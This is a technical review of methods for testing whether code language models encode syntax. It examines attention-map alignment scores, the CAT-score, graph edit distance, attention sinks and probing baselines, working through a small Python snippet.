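The `else` that matches the first `if` is 23 tokens after it, and another `else` comes earlier. Replacing the inner statement with `p(); p(); p(); p(x);` removes the earlier `else` and leaves the matching one 23 tokens away. If we instead add one more `p();` before the inner `if`, the matching `else` is 27 tokens away.

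| Body of the first `if` | Next `else` | 23 tokens ahead | Matching the braces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four calls, no inner `if` | right | right | right |
| Inner `if` and `else` | wrong | right | right |
| Extra call, then inner `if` and `else` | wrong | wrong | right |

Only a head that tracks nesting in some form would pass all three tests. In Python, a rule that looked for an `else` with the same indentation as the `if` would pass equivalent tests. Java without braces can exclude that rule, because in `if (a) if (b) p(); else q();` the `else` belongs to the second `if` however the programmer indents it. If the `else` were aligned with the first `if`, the indentation rule would pair them incorrectly.

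*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with 80,000 artificial English sentences. It tested probes on hidden states instead of attention, but the design would carry over to code. Some sentences put adverbs between a subject and its verb, which adds distance without a competing noun. Others insert a phrase containing another noun, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", which puts the wrong noun right beside the verb. In a third set, clauses nest inside one another while the innermost subject and verb stay adjacent, which changes depth but not distance.

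Both distance and depth lowered accuracy. A gap of three words reduced it by about 40 percentage points, and one inserted phrase made wrong analyses outnumber right ones. The same probes had far outperformed a distance-based baseline on ordinary text, so an average over ordinary text can hide a strong dependence on position. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that the probe may be at fault, because most of the related words in its training data were neighbours. Failure on sentences that separate related words therefore need not mean that the model lacks the structure.

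Artificial examples can be unlike anything in a model's training data, so an alternative is to keep real programs and compare only pairs of tokens that are equally far apart. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored a probe separately on each of 42 English relations. They then predicted the scores from three quantities: the average distance between the related words, the variation in that distance, and the diversity of the governing words. These accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in BERT's scores, and the pattern held in four other models. With the other two quantities fixed, doubling the typical distance lowered a relation's score by about 17 points.

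Differences between relations in a table of scores like the one for CodeSyntax may therefore partly reflect how far apart the related tokens are and how much their words vary. For example, the link from `if` to `else` always joins the same two words, while an assignment can join any name to any expression. Grouping scores by relation alone doesn't separate these effects from syntax.

To match for distance, an analyst can compare related and unrelated pairs at each distance $\delta$:

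$$D_\delta = P(\text{hit} \mid \text{related}, \delta) - P(\text{hit} \mid \text{unrelated}, \delta)$$

Here a hit means a token's largest weight goes to the token $\delta$ places ahead. In `if x > 0: y = x`, six pairs are two places apart, and two of them are labelled edges under the first-token measure (`x` to `0`, and `y` to the last `x`). A head that always attends two places ahead hits all six, so its accuracy on the two edges is perfect but its $D_2$ is zero.

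A head that attended two ahead only from names would hit the two edges and none of the other four pairs, so its $D_2$ would be 1 even if it had no information about nesting. The kinds of token therefore have to match as well as the distances. Arithmetic expressions can meet both conditions. In `a + b * c`, the names `b` and `c` are siblings, because Python multiplies first. In `a * b + c`, they are the same distance apart and still have an operator between them, but they are not siblings. A head might get both expressions right by linking names across every `*`, but it would then fail on `a * b * c`, where `b` and `c` are not siblings because Python groups `a` with `b` first.

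Tokens that are far apart in the syntax tree can be close together in the text. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) tests code models on pairs from 2 to 6 edges apart in the tree and presents the larger distances as long-range cases. Some of its data-flow examples do span long stretches of text, with two mentions of a variable 1,099 tokens apart in one and 1,486 in another. But the first `x` and `y` in the running example are 6 edges apart in tree-sitter's tree and only four tokens apart in the text. Results must be broken down by both distances to show which one a model finds difficult.

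### Newer models

The CodeSyntax scores are all for encoders from 2021 or earlier. Anand and colleagues and Ma and colleagues examined the attention of later decoders, but with other measures. CodeSyntax would need changes before it could be used on decoders. Its edges generally run forward through the code, from `if` to `else` or from a function to its arguments, and a token in a decoder can't attend to later tokens. Even an excellent decoder would therefore get close to zero if scored as the paper describes.

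Reversing the edges would solve that, but the baselines would need refitting because finding the `if` that belongs to an `else` is a different task from finding the `else` that belongs to an `if`. The rule would become "the previous `if`", which fails when the body contains a complete inner `if` statement. The analyst would also have to exclude the first token of the input, as with the count of strong weights.

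Another way to test decoders is to have them write code where the right answer depends on nesting. In the bracket-closing task of *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, the correct number of closing brackets depends on how many are still open, so it can't be found from a fixed offset or the nearest keyword. The paper measures how much each part of the model shifts the output toward the right number over a wrong one, and on this task attention mattered more than the feed-forward layers. A model that scores low on agreement with a parser's edges could still succeed at such a task. Similarly, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found that across 32 models tested in English, the syntax that probes recovered from hidden states did not predict how well the models handled specific grammatical constructions.

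## Comparing whole attention maps with whole trees

CodeSyntax looks for the best head for each relation, so its results are weak evidence of how well a complete attention map matches a complete tree. Two other measures each score that match with a single number. The CAT-score is the share of relevant token pairs on which the map and tree agree, and graph edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one into the other. Both depend on how many links the map and tree contain, as well as on whether the links match.

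### How the CAT-score works

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *CAT-probing*, build two matrices for each program. One contains the attention weights $A_{ij}$ between code tokens, apparently averaged over all the heads in a layer, and the other contains the distances $D_{ij}$ between the same tokens in the tree. With cut-offs $\theta_A$ and $\theta_D$, the score over a set of programs $C$ is

$$\text{CAT} = \frac{\sum_{C}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}[A_{ij} > \theta_A \text{ and } D_{ij} < \theta_D]}{\sum_{C}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}[A_{ij} > \theta_A \text{ or } D_{ij} < \theta_D]}$$

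The CAT-score divides the number of pairs with both high attention and a small distance by the number with either. Attention is high if it is in the top quarter of the weights, and a distance is small if it is in the bottom quarter of the distances. A score of 1 would mean that the high-attention pairs and the close pairs are the same. Unlike the share of strong attention on siblings, the CAT-score also falls when close pairs lack high attention.

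Chen and colleagues first remove many of the tokens, keeping only the types that tend to receive high attention in each language. In Python these are names, the keywords `for`, `if`, `def` and `return`, and some punctuation. The snippet `if x > 0: y = x` therefore loses `>` and `0`, which removes three of its seven sibling pairs.

The evidence for the measure comes from comparing its scores with how well models write short descriptions of code. GraphCodeBERT scores higher than CodeBERT, and CodeBERT higher than RoBERTa, in nearly every layer and language, and the quality of their descriptions follows the same order. A fourth model, UniXcoder, does not fit the pattern.

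### What unrelated signals would score

If attention had nothing to do with the tree, a quarter of the close pairs would still have high attention by chance. Those pairs make up 1/16 of the total, while pairs with either property make up 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16, or 7/16. The expected score is therefore 1/7, about 0.14. More generally, if a share $a$ of the pairs has high attention and a share $d$ is close in the tree, independent signals score

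$$\frac{ad}{a + d - ad}$$

The general formula matters because tree distances are whole numbers, so many pairs have a distance exactly equal to the cut-off. Only pairs strictly below the cut-off count as close, and these can be far fewer than a quarter of all pairs.

Statisticians call this ratio of overlap to union the Jaccard index. Ecologists use it to compare the places where two species occur, and *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* provides a test of it against a null model in which the two species are independent. The same test could show whether a CAT-score is higher than expected by chance, but attention that depends only on position could pass it easily because such attention is not independent of the tree.

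### Text distance inside the ground truth

Position is a particular problem here because Chen and colleagues add an edge between every two neighbouring leaves before measuring distances, to make the tree better connected. Adjacent tokens are then always 1 edge apart, closer than non-adjacent siblings, which are 2 apart. In the snippet, `:` and `y` are 5 edges apart in the parser's tree but only 1 apart in the altered one.

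The extra edges raise the rank correlation between tree distance and text distance in the snippet from 0.61 to 0.95. The seven closest of the 28 token pairs were siblings in the original tree, but in the altered tree they are neighbouring tokens. A head that attended only to the tokens directly before and after would therefore get a perfect score of 1 against the altered tree, compared with 0.40 against the original.

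Using only eight tokens exaggerates the effect, because the tree has more shortcuts between distant tokens in longer programs, but the effect doesn't disappear there. The table gives scores for the ten-line program made by repeating the snippet, with every token kept and no token paired with itself. The positional map gives high attention to every pair of tokens within ten places of each other, just under a quarter of all pairs.

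| Attention map | Parser's tree | Tree with extra edges |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equally many links | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| All tokens within ten places | 0.17 | 0.42 |

Both random scores are below 1/7 because of ties. In the parser's tree, 10 per cent of the pairs fall strictly below the cut-off, and in the altered tree 17 per cent do.

Chen and colleagues plot their scores by layer on axes from 0.15 to 0.50 for Java and JavaScript, 0.25 to 0.50 for Go and 0.15 to 0.45 for Python. Most of that range is above chance, but a map with no information about nesting can reach 0.42 on the toy program. The scores would be easier to interpret next to those of a positional map on the same programs and scores from the unaltered tree.

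### Choosing tokens by the attention they receive

The token filter doesn't necessarily raise the score. If the analyst recomputes both cut-offs after filtering, unrelated signals should still score about 1/7. But removing the tokens that receive little attention removes many of the pairs that the map misses, so the score no longer measures agreement with the whole tree.

The filter also makes the score measure different things in different languages. In one Go example, 7 of 27 tokens remain, and all except `return` are names of types, fields or methods. In a Java example, the 9 of 22 tokens that remain are `public`, `return` and punctuation. A high score for Go would therefore mostly reflect how attention relates names to each other, while a high score for Java would mostly reflect how it relates keywords and punctuation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not entirely avoid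 setting parameters by hand. Of these hand-set choices, the token types may matter more than the quartiles.

### Three models in the expected order

Three models can be ranked in six ways, so an unrelated measure would match their ranking by description quality one time in six. Repeating the comparison in four languages adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same three models appear each time. The models also differ in how much code-related training they have had, and any quantity that rises with such training would give the same ranking, even if it had nothing to do with syntax.

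UniXcoder is an exception, which is awkward because its training data included flattened syntax trees, so one might expect a measure of attention to code structure to suit it best. The published instructions for *CAT-probing* also include fine-tuning each model to write descriptions before scoring its attention. If the reported scores come from that procedure, they partly reflect what the models learned from the task used to validate the measure. A more convincing validation would use many versions of one model, such as those from different points in its training, and check whether the CAT-score predicts quality better than the amount of training does.

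Researchers have since used agreement between attention and the tree as a training target. *Structure-aware Fine-tuning for Code Pre-trained Models* (2024) adds a penalty based on the Sinkhorn divergence between the attention matrix and a matrix of tree distances. This divergence is roughly how much mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. After such training, a better match with the tree shows that the penalty worked and is no longer evidence that the model learned syntax from code alone.

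### Graph edit distance

Anand and colleagues treat the attention map as a graph in which each code token is a node and each weight above their 0.05 cut-off is a link. A second graph links sibling tokens in the syntax tree. They compute the graph edit distance, which is the smallest number of links one must add or delete to make the graphs match, and divide it by the number of tokens. Lower values mean better agreement.

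What the number means depends on whether each token must match itself. If it must, the distance simply counts the links that occur in one graph but not in the other. *Network comparison and the within-ensemble graph distance* (2020) calls this the Hamming distance. With $M$ for the model's links, $T$ for the tree's links and $n$ for the number of tokens, the distance per token is

$$\frac{|M| + |T| - 2\,|M \cap T|}{n}$$

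If tokens may match freely, the distance compares only the shapes of the graphs. The sibling graph of the snippet has two triangles (`x`, `>`, `0` and `y`, `=`, `x`) and a link between `if` and `:`. A head might link the first three tokens in a triangle, the next three in another, and the last two to each other. Only two of its seven links would join siblings, but the graph would have the same shape, so the distance would be 0. If each token had to match itself, the distance would be 10 changes, or 1.25 per token.

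Anand and colleagues do not say whether they used fixed or free matching. They note that both graphs have the same nodes, which suggests fixed matching. But they also define the target as an isomorphic graph, meaning one with the same shape, and assign zero cost to every operation except adding or deleting a link. They computed the distances with the *graph_edit_distance* function in the Python library NetworkX. According to its documentation, the function ignores what the nodes stand for unless the user supplies a matching rule or a cost for substituting one node for another. Their description, taken literally, therefore implies free matching.

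The running time also suggests a search over possible matchings. According to stg-tud's *code-LLM-critical-evaluation*, the repository with the paper's code, the calculation takes about ten hours for each layer of a model. That is 12 seconds for each of the 3,000 programs, whereas counting mismatched links in graphs of this size should take a small fraction of a second. However, the general-purpose function might be slow even when the matching is fixed. If the search stopped at a time limit, NetworkX would have returned the best distance found by then, which may be larger than the true one.

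### Why sparse maps do well

Fixed matching would be more sensible, but it is also biased. Each correct link lowers the distance by one and each wrong link raises it by one, so a head with precision below 50 per cent scores worse than a head with no links. The table shows this for the snippet, along with the Jaccard index of the same links.

| Head | Links | Correct links | Distance per token | Jaccard index |
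|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Next token | 7 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Two tokens ahead | 6 | 2 | 1.13 | 0.18 |
| All siblings and eight other pairs | 15 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The last head finds every sibling pair but scores worse than an empty map by edit distance, while the Jaccard index ranks it first. *Tracking network dynamics* (2018), a survey of ways to compare graphs, describes the general problem that the Hamming distance doesn't separate real differences between graphs from differences in how many links they have. The Jaccard distance reduces this problem by dividing by the number of links that occur in either graph.

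The number of links in the ground truth has a similar effect. Anand and colleagues found that every model's attention was closest to the data-flow graph, but data-flow graphs can be much sparser than sibling graphs. In the snippet, a graph with the single link between `y` and the last `x` is 0.13 per token away from an empty map, while the sibling graph is 0.88 away. An empty map would therefore seem to represent data flow better than syntax. Anand and colleagues' recall figures, around half for data flow and 30 to 40 per cent for syntax, support the same conclusion better because an empty map would have zero recall on both.

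### The missing links between keywords and names

Anand and colleagues base one of their main claims on edit distance. They compare attention with two versions of the sibling graph, one complete and one with only the links between tokens that are not names. The distance from attention to the complete graph is 1.5 to 2 times the distance to the smaller one. They conclude that attention lacks the additional links, which they describe as links between syntactic tokens (keywords, operators and punctuation) and names.

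With fixed matching, it is possible to work out what the rise implies. Let $K$ be the set of added links. Each one that the head lacks raises the distance by one, and each one that it has lowers the distance by one, since that link was previously surplus. The total change is

$$\Delta = |K| - 2\,|M \cap K|$$

The distance falls only if the head has more than half of the added links. A rise shows that the head has fewer than half of them, which is a much weaker conclusion than that it has none.

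The snippet's smaller graph contains two links, `if` with `:` and `>` with `0`, and its complete graph adds five. A head might find only the two original links and two of the new ones, `x` with `>` and `y` with `=`. It would then have two links that the smaller graph lacks and be missing three that the complete graph contains. Its distance would be 2 from the smaller graph and 3 from the complete one, even though it found two of the four pairs that join a name to another kind of token.

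The factor is hard to interpret because Anand and colleagues do not report how many links the larger graph adds. Suppose the distance to the smaller graph is 1 per token. If the larger graph adds one link per token, a factor of 2 means that attention has none of the added links, and a factor of 1.5 means that it has a quarter of them. If the larger graph adds two links per token, the same factors mean that attention has a quarter and three eighths of them, respectively.

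The added links also include more than Anand and colleagues' description suggests. Two names can be siblings, such as `y` and the last `x` in the assignment, or the arguments `a` and `b` in `f(a, b)`. These pairs are in the complete graph but not the smaller one, so part of the rise may come from missing links between names.

If tokens could match freely, the argument fails, because a difference in shape can't show which tokens a head failed to link. The claim may still be true, and Anand and colleagues' other results are compatible with it. Computing recall separately for pairs of names, pairs of other tokens and mixed pairs would be a direct test, and simpler than the edit distance. The test would need more than one rule for merging subwords, because averaging over them lowers the weights of long names.

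### Whether larger models encode less syntax

Anand and colleagues also report that larger models' attention encodes syntactic relations worse than that of smaller models, even when the larger models do better on benchmarks. Their models range from 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, all small by current standards. A more serious problem is that the models differ in architecture as well as size. The small ones include encoders such as CodeBERT, while the largest, CodeGen, is a decoder.

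A decoder's causal mask keeps it from attending to later tokens, so the decoder can link each sibling pair in only one direction. If the graphs are directed, it can have at most half of the links that the complete sibling graph adds, so the change $\Delta$ can't be negative, however well the decoder's attention follows the syntax.

The CAT-score has the same problem. The closest quarter of the pairs includes as many forward pairs as backward ones, and a decoder can attend only to the backward half. Even if its strongest weights covered that whole half, the overlap would be 1/8 of all pairs and the union 3/8, so its score could not exceed 1/3. Chen and colleagues say they focused mainly on encoders. Their measure would need to use only the backward pairs for decoders.

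### Attention sinks

Decoders tend to put unused attention on the first token, an example of what researchers call an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces the pattern to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so it gets no information from the rest of the text, but every later token can attend to it. That makes it a convenient place for attention that isn't useful elsewhere.

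Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that these sinks prevent over-mixing, in which the hidden states of different tokens blend together as attention repeatedly combines them. A head that puts most of its weight on the first token changes the other tokens very little. If they are right, a layer full of sinks may be limiting how much it mixes tokens, and its low alignment score would not show that the model had failed to learn how the tokens are related.

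*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes earlier findings that sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens, which have no syntax. In its own measurements of Llama-2-7B, a general-purpose decoder, attention to the first token starts low and then jumps at around layer 2, where the length of that token's hidden-state vector also jumps. If CodeGen behaves similarly, a strong sink would affect most of its layers, including the deeper ones where Anand and colleagues found hardly any syntactic relations.

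A sink can look like a loss of syntax when the cut-off is fixed, because it pushes the other weights below the cut-off even if their relative sizes are unchanged. Anand and colleagues illustrate their choice of 0.05 with layers of CodeBERT and CodeT5, but the best cut-off for CodeGen could be much lower.

Quartile cut-offs are less sensitive to this, because if every token gave the same share of its attention to the sink, the other weights would all shrink by the same factor and keep their order. Chen and colleagues found that CAT-scores fall in deeper layers and attribute the decline to "special" tokens that draw attention. A uniform reduction would barely change the ranking of the remaining pairs, so their explanation works best if those tokens draw more attention from some positions than from others.

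Excluding the first token may not be enough for larger models. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports additional sinks that emerge in the middle layers of some models but are absent or very weak in small base models. These sinks could therefore produce the sort of size difference that Anand and colleagues describe. However, the paper's examples from a 14-billion-parameter model working on competition mathematics are at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530, and a short Python function might end before any such sink appeared.

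Attention sinks also occur in models without a causal mask. Diffusion language models generate text by repeatedly refining all positions, and each position can attend in both directions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sinks in these models that move between refinement steps and often fall on mask tokens or whitespace. For code, where line breaks and indentation are frequent, an analyst would have to locate the sinks in each attention map instead of relying on a fixed list of positions.

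### Relations spread over several heads

Anand and colleagues score only the best head in each layer. A larger model that divides syntactic relations among more heads can therefore score lower even when the layer as a whole covers more of them. But having more heads also makes it more likely that one will score high by chance, so the number of heads can bias the comparison in either direction.

Some evidence suggests that decoders use several heads to process syntax. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* identified multiple heads that are critical to closing brackets correctly. Its results are preliminary, cover one kind of task, and do not show that larger models spread the work more widely than smaller ones.

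Testing the effect of size would require several models of different sizes with the same architecture and training data. Researchers could measure only the token pairs that each model's attention mask allows, remove the attention sinks, rescale the remaining weights, and then keep the same number of links per token in every model. They could also combine the heads in each layer before computing recall, so that a model would not score lower for spreading links across several heads. If the larger models still recovered fewer sibling pairs than the smaller ones, by more than the difference between their positional baselines, the decline would be much harder to attribute to the measure.

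## Reading tree distance and node types from hidden states

Comparing an attention map with a tree requires choosing heads, cut-offs and tokens to exclude. Probing the hidden states avoids most of these choices. A probe learns to predict a property from the unchanged model's hidden states, such as the distance between two tokens in the tree or the type of construct around a token. But the probe can also learn a rule from its training labels that has little to do with what the model learned about syntax, so its scores need their own baselines.

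### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning designed their structural probe for English, and Wan and colleagues adapted it to code. The whole probe is one matrix $B$. For two tokens with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$, it computes

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

That is, it subtracts one hidden state from the other, multiplies the result by $B$, squares every entry and adds the squares up. Training adjusts $B$ until this number is close to the number of edges between the two tokens in the syntax tree, $d_T(i,j)$:

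$$\min_B \sum_{c}\frac{1}{|c|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(i,j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\,\Big|$$

In `if x > 0: y = x`, the first `x` is 2 edges from `0` and 6 from `y`. If the current $B$ gives distances of 2.5 and 4, these pairs add errors of 0.5 and 2. Long programs contain far more pairs, so dividing the total error by the squared number of tokens, $|c|^2$, keeps them from dominating the total across programs.

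The probe uses squared distance because squared distances can reproduce any tree exactly. Suppose every edge of the tree has its own dimension, and each token's vector has a 1 for each edge on its path from the root and a 0 everywhere else. Two tokens' vectors then differ only in the dimensions for the edges on the path between them, so their squared distance equals their tree distance. The snippet needs 12 dimensions for this, and CodeBERT has 768. Ordinary distance cannot reproduce even a node with three children, because the node would have to lie halfway between each pair of children.

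A high score means that a linear transformation of the hidden states arranges the tokens roughly in this way. Although the probe has a simple form, it can be large, with 589,824 parameters if $B$ keeps all 768 dimensions.

### Scores for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT

Wan and colleagues trained the probe on programs of up to 100 tokens. They scored it by the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and true distances, averaged over programs of 5 to 50 tokens. The results for Python were:

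| Hidden states | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT, input vectors | 0.60 |
| CodeBERT, layer 1 | 0.69 |
| CodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.85 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.86 |

Layer 5 scored best in both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. GraphCodeBERT scored slightly higher than CodeBERT at every layer in Python, Java and PHP, which makes the small difference less likely to be noise. The difference is still weak evidence that building syntax into training helps, since GraphCodeBERT adds data flow rather than syntax.

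Wan and colleagues also write that "all pairs of words know their syntactic distance", but a rank correlation can't show that. A probe that placed every token exactly one edge too far from `if` would still get a perfect correlation, even though every distance was wrong. However, 0.85 is closer to the maximum than it looks, because the true distances from `if` contain ties (3 edges to each of `x`, `>` and `0`, and 5 to each of `y`, `=` and the last `x`), while the probe's estimates almost never tie exactly. Even a probe that put these groups in the right order would reach only about 0.93 for `if`.

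### What text order alone predicts

The study's only comparison is with the input vectors. It has no linear-order baseline, meaning a rule that predicts tree distance from the number of positions between two tokens. For the `if` in the snippet, the two distances are:

| Token | `x` | `>` | `0` | `:` | `y` | `=` | `x` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions from `if` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
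| Edges from `if` | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Their rank correlation is 0.69, which happens to equal the score of CodeBERT's first layer. Across the eight tokens, the correlation ranges from −0.42 for `:` to 0.96 for `>` and averages 0.56. If the evaluation counts each token's distance to itself, which is zero by both measures, the average rises to 0.72. Wan and colleagues don't say whether they counted these zeros.

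Text order predicts tree distance less well in longer programs. With the snippet repeated on five lines, the correlation for the first `if` drops to 0.43, because the tree distance to a token on another line doesn't depend on how far away that line is. Subtracting 0.69, or any other figure from a toy example, from the published 0.85 would therefore be wrong. The baseline has to come from the same test programs, averaged over the same lengths.

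The structural probe could easily learn a rule based on text distance. A chain in which each token links only to the next is also a tree, so the probe's squared distances can match text distance as exactly as they can match distance in a syntax tree. This only requires hidden states that encode each token's position in a suitable form.

The input vectors only partly substitute for the missing baseline. Wan and colleagues describe them as the word embedding before the transformer layers, so it is unclear whether they include the position vectors. If they don't, the two `x`s in the snippet have identical vectors, and the probe must put them at distance 0 although they are 6 edges apart. The score of 0.60 would then come from the tokens' identities alone, for example because `def` is always near the top of the tree. If they do include position, the 0.60 already reflects some of the information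 in text order. The rise to 0.85 shows that the layers add something, but without the baseline nobody can tell how much of it is syntax.

### Objections to tree distance

Ma and colleagues doubt that tree distance measures syntactic closeness. In one of their examples, a function's parameter `b` is 4 edges from the next parameter, `c`, and also 4 edges from the keyword `return` in the last statement. Most programmers would say that `b` has more to do with `c`. This is a fair objection to interpreting a single distance, but a weaker one to using the distances between all the tokens, because together those exact distances determine how the tree branches, though not its node labels.

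Ma and colleagues' other objection rests on a measurement in CodeBERT. In a function that compares `a` with `b` and later returns `a`, the two names in the condition are 2 edges apart in the tree, and the two mentions of `a` are 4 edges apart. In the hidden states, however, `a` and `b` are farther apart (85.45) than the two mentions of `a` (65.78). They conclude that distances in the tree and in the model need not agree. But these are raw distances, computed without a matrix $B$, so they aren't evidence against the structural probe.

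They do suggest that raw distance depends heavily on which token a vector belongs to. Anand and colleagues found the same with t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions and keeps neighbours together where possible. Hidden states formed groups by kind of token, such as all the opening brackets, and tokens that belong together syntactically, such as `def` and its colon, were not close. Anand and colleagues take this to contradict the earlier probing studies, but a map of raw distances can't show what a linear transformation would recover. The map does show how prominent token identity is in these vectors, which causes problems when a probe predicts node types.

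### Probes for node types and tree paths

A node-type probe is usually a linear classifier. It takes one token's hidden state, computes a weighted sum of the entries for each possible label, and chooses the label with the highest sum. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, trained such a probe to choose among 20 types of Java syntax-tree node. Their 10,000 examples were balanced across the types, so random guessing would score 5 per cent.

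| Model | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | English | 89.90% |
| CodeBERT | code and descriptions | 89.45% |
| GraphCodeBERT | the same, plus data flow | 85.50% |
| CodeBERTa | code and descriptions | 92.55% |

Karmakar and Robbes found it surprising that BERT did so well. They suggest that training on code was less effective than people had assumed.

Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, tested two other properties of the tree. One is the path from the root to a token, written as a list of child numbers. In the snippet, the path to the first `x` is [1, 2, 1] because the file's first child is the `if` statement, whose second child is the comparison, whose first child is `x`. The path to the last `x` is [1, 4, 1, 1, 3]. Their probe had to choose among the 15 most frequent paths in a set of Java methods. It was wrong for 1.1 to 1.4 per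 cent of tokens with the encoders of CodeT5 and PLBART, another encoder-decoder model trained on code. The other property is the depth of the whole tree, which the probe estimated with an average error of 0.82 to 0.87 levels.

The baselines were stricter than random guessing. For paths, the baseline was a lookup table that gives each subword its most frequent path. For depth, it was a straight line that predicts depth from the number of tokens, since longer methods tend to have deeper trees. The models beat both baselines, and BERT did worse than the code models on both tasks.

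This is better evidence of learning from code than the node-type result, although it doesn't control for position. The most frequent paths are probably in the method signature, which every method has and where tokens such as `public` appear in a regular order. A table that used both the subword and its position might have scored much closer to the models.

Troshin and Chirkova also masked parts of the input. Masking punctuation hurt PLBART most, bringing it down to about BERT's level, while masking keywords made little difference. PLBART's performance may have dropped because the model uses brackets and braces to track nesting. But when the probed token is itself a bracket, masking it also removes its identity, so the drop may have more than one cause.

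### When the token gives away the label

BERT's 89.90 per cent is less surprising if the tokens nearly determine the labels. A `for` in Java almost always belongs to a `for` loop. A probe can learn this association from a few examples with any model that gives different tokens different vectors, including one trained only on English.

If each token in the snippet is labelled with its parent's type, `if` and `:` get the label `if_statement`. The tokens `x`, `>` and `0` get `comparison_operator`, and `y`, `=` and the last `x` get `assignment`. A lookup table fitted to the snippet gets seven of the eight tokens right, or 88 per cent. It misses one `x` because it has to give both the same label, and their correct labels differ. A probe on hidden states could beat the table only on that token. If the labels were the tokens' own types, both `x`s would be identifiers and the table would score 100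 per cent.

Karmakar and Robbes suggest that GraphCodeBERT scored low because it misses its data-flow context when the prediction is based on a single code token. This may mean that the model received one token at a time, in which case the task's results can't be evidence about how it uses context.

Ma and colleagues make their labels harder to guess by combining a token's own type with its parent's. An opening bracket then has one label around an `if` condition and another in a call. This limits how well a lookup table can predict the label, although the token just before the bracket, `if` or a method's name, is still enough to determine it.

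Parent labels cause a different problem in decoders. In `if x > 0:`, a decoder's hidden state at `x` does not depend on the `>` that follows. If the next token were a colon, the parent of `x` would be `if_statement` instead of `comparison_operator`, but the hidden state would be the same. A decoder's hidden state cannot determine a label that depends on later text, so decoders and encoders have different maximum scores on such tasks.

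### Control tasks and other checks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a general check in 2019, the control task. The experimenter gives every distinct token a random label and keeps it fixed throughout the data, so that `for` might always count as an `assignment`. The model can't have learned these labels, and a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

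$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

Suppose one probe scores 90 per cent on real node types and 85 per cent on random control labels, while another scores 88 and 40. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores, so the first probe's is 5 points and the second's is 48. The second result is better evidence about the model, despite the lower accuracy. For keywords, even a good probe will have low selectivity, because their real labels are as easy to memorise as the random ones.

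Tree distance needs a different control because each label belongs to a pair of tokens. One option is to train the structural probe on each program's hidden states but with the tree of another program of the same length. The probe's score must then come from text order and the usual shape of programs.

Description-length probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced in 2020, measures how much effort a probe needs as well as how well it ends up doing. Imagine sending all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without help, trains a probe on them, uses its predictions to compress the next block, then retrains on everything sent so far and continues. With $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks, the total length in bits is

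$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_k\big(y_{t_k+1},\dots,y_{t_{k+1}} \mid h\big)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $t_k$ labels. With 20 node types, each label in the first block costs 4.3 bits. Later, a label costs 1 bit if the probe gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.07 bits at 0.95. A probe that reaches 90 per cent accuracy after 100 examples therefore produces a much shorter message than one that needs 5,000.

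Karmakar and Robbes trained their probes on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. For detecting misspelled types such as `flaot`, GraphCodeBERT did better with 100 examples than BERT did with 10,000. They found no such advantage for tagging node types. Measuring description length would probably show that training on code helps a lot with detecting misspellings and little with tagging node types.

An untrained-model baseline runs the same probe on a network with random weights. Each layer of this network adds its output to the previous vector, so the hidden states still carry the token's identity, mixed with some information about other tokens. The trained model should score well above this baseline, as CodeBERT did when Hernández López and colleagues rebuilt whole trees from its hidden states. Wan and colleagues' input vectors can't replace the baseline, because they come from training and no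 layer has mixed in information from other tokens. Part of the rise from 0.60 to 0.69 at layer 1 could come from this mixing alone.

The test data can also be limited to tokens absent from the probe's training data. Karmakar and Robbes (2023) did this in *INSPECT* for ten classes of Java keywords, operators and symbols. For primitive types, the probe might be trained on `int` and `double` and tested on `float` and `short`, which a lookup table built from the training data would not contain. A split by variable names would work the same way, but names such as `exit_code` and `exit_status` share the subword `exit`, so a strict split has to separate subwords too. Another *INSPECT* task shows why testing on unseen tokens matters. The probe must classify single names, given without any code, as packages, classes, methods or variables. Java's naming conventions reveal much of the answer, so a good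 score need not involve syntax.

### A layer-by-layer probe of newer models

Studies of newer models use few of these checks. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* trained a linear node-type probe at every layer of two decoders, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on code in five languages. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve across the layers, highest in the earliest layers and lowest around layer 9 in the Llama model and layer 36 in the Qwen model. The paper combines this result with evidence that hidden states in the middle layers change little when variables are renamed or when the same function is written in another language. It concludes that the middle layers are "concept layers", which represent what the code does and omit fine syntactic detail.

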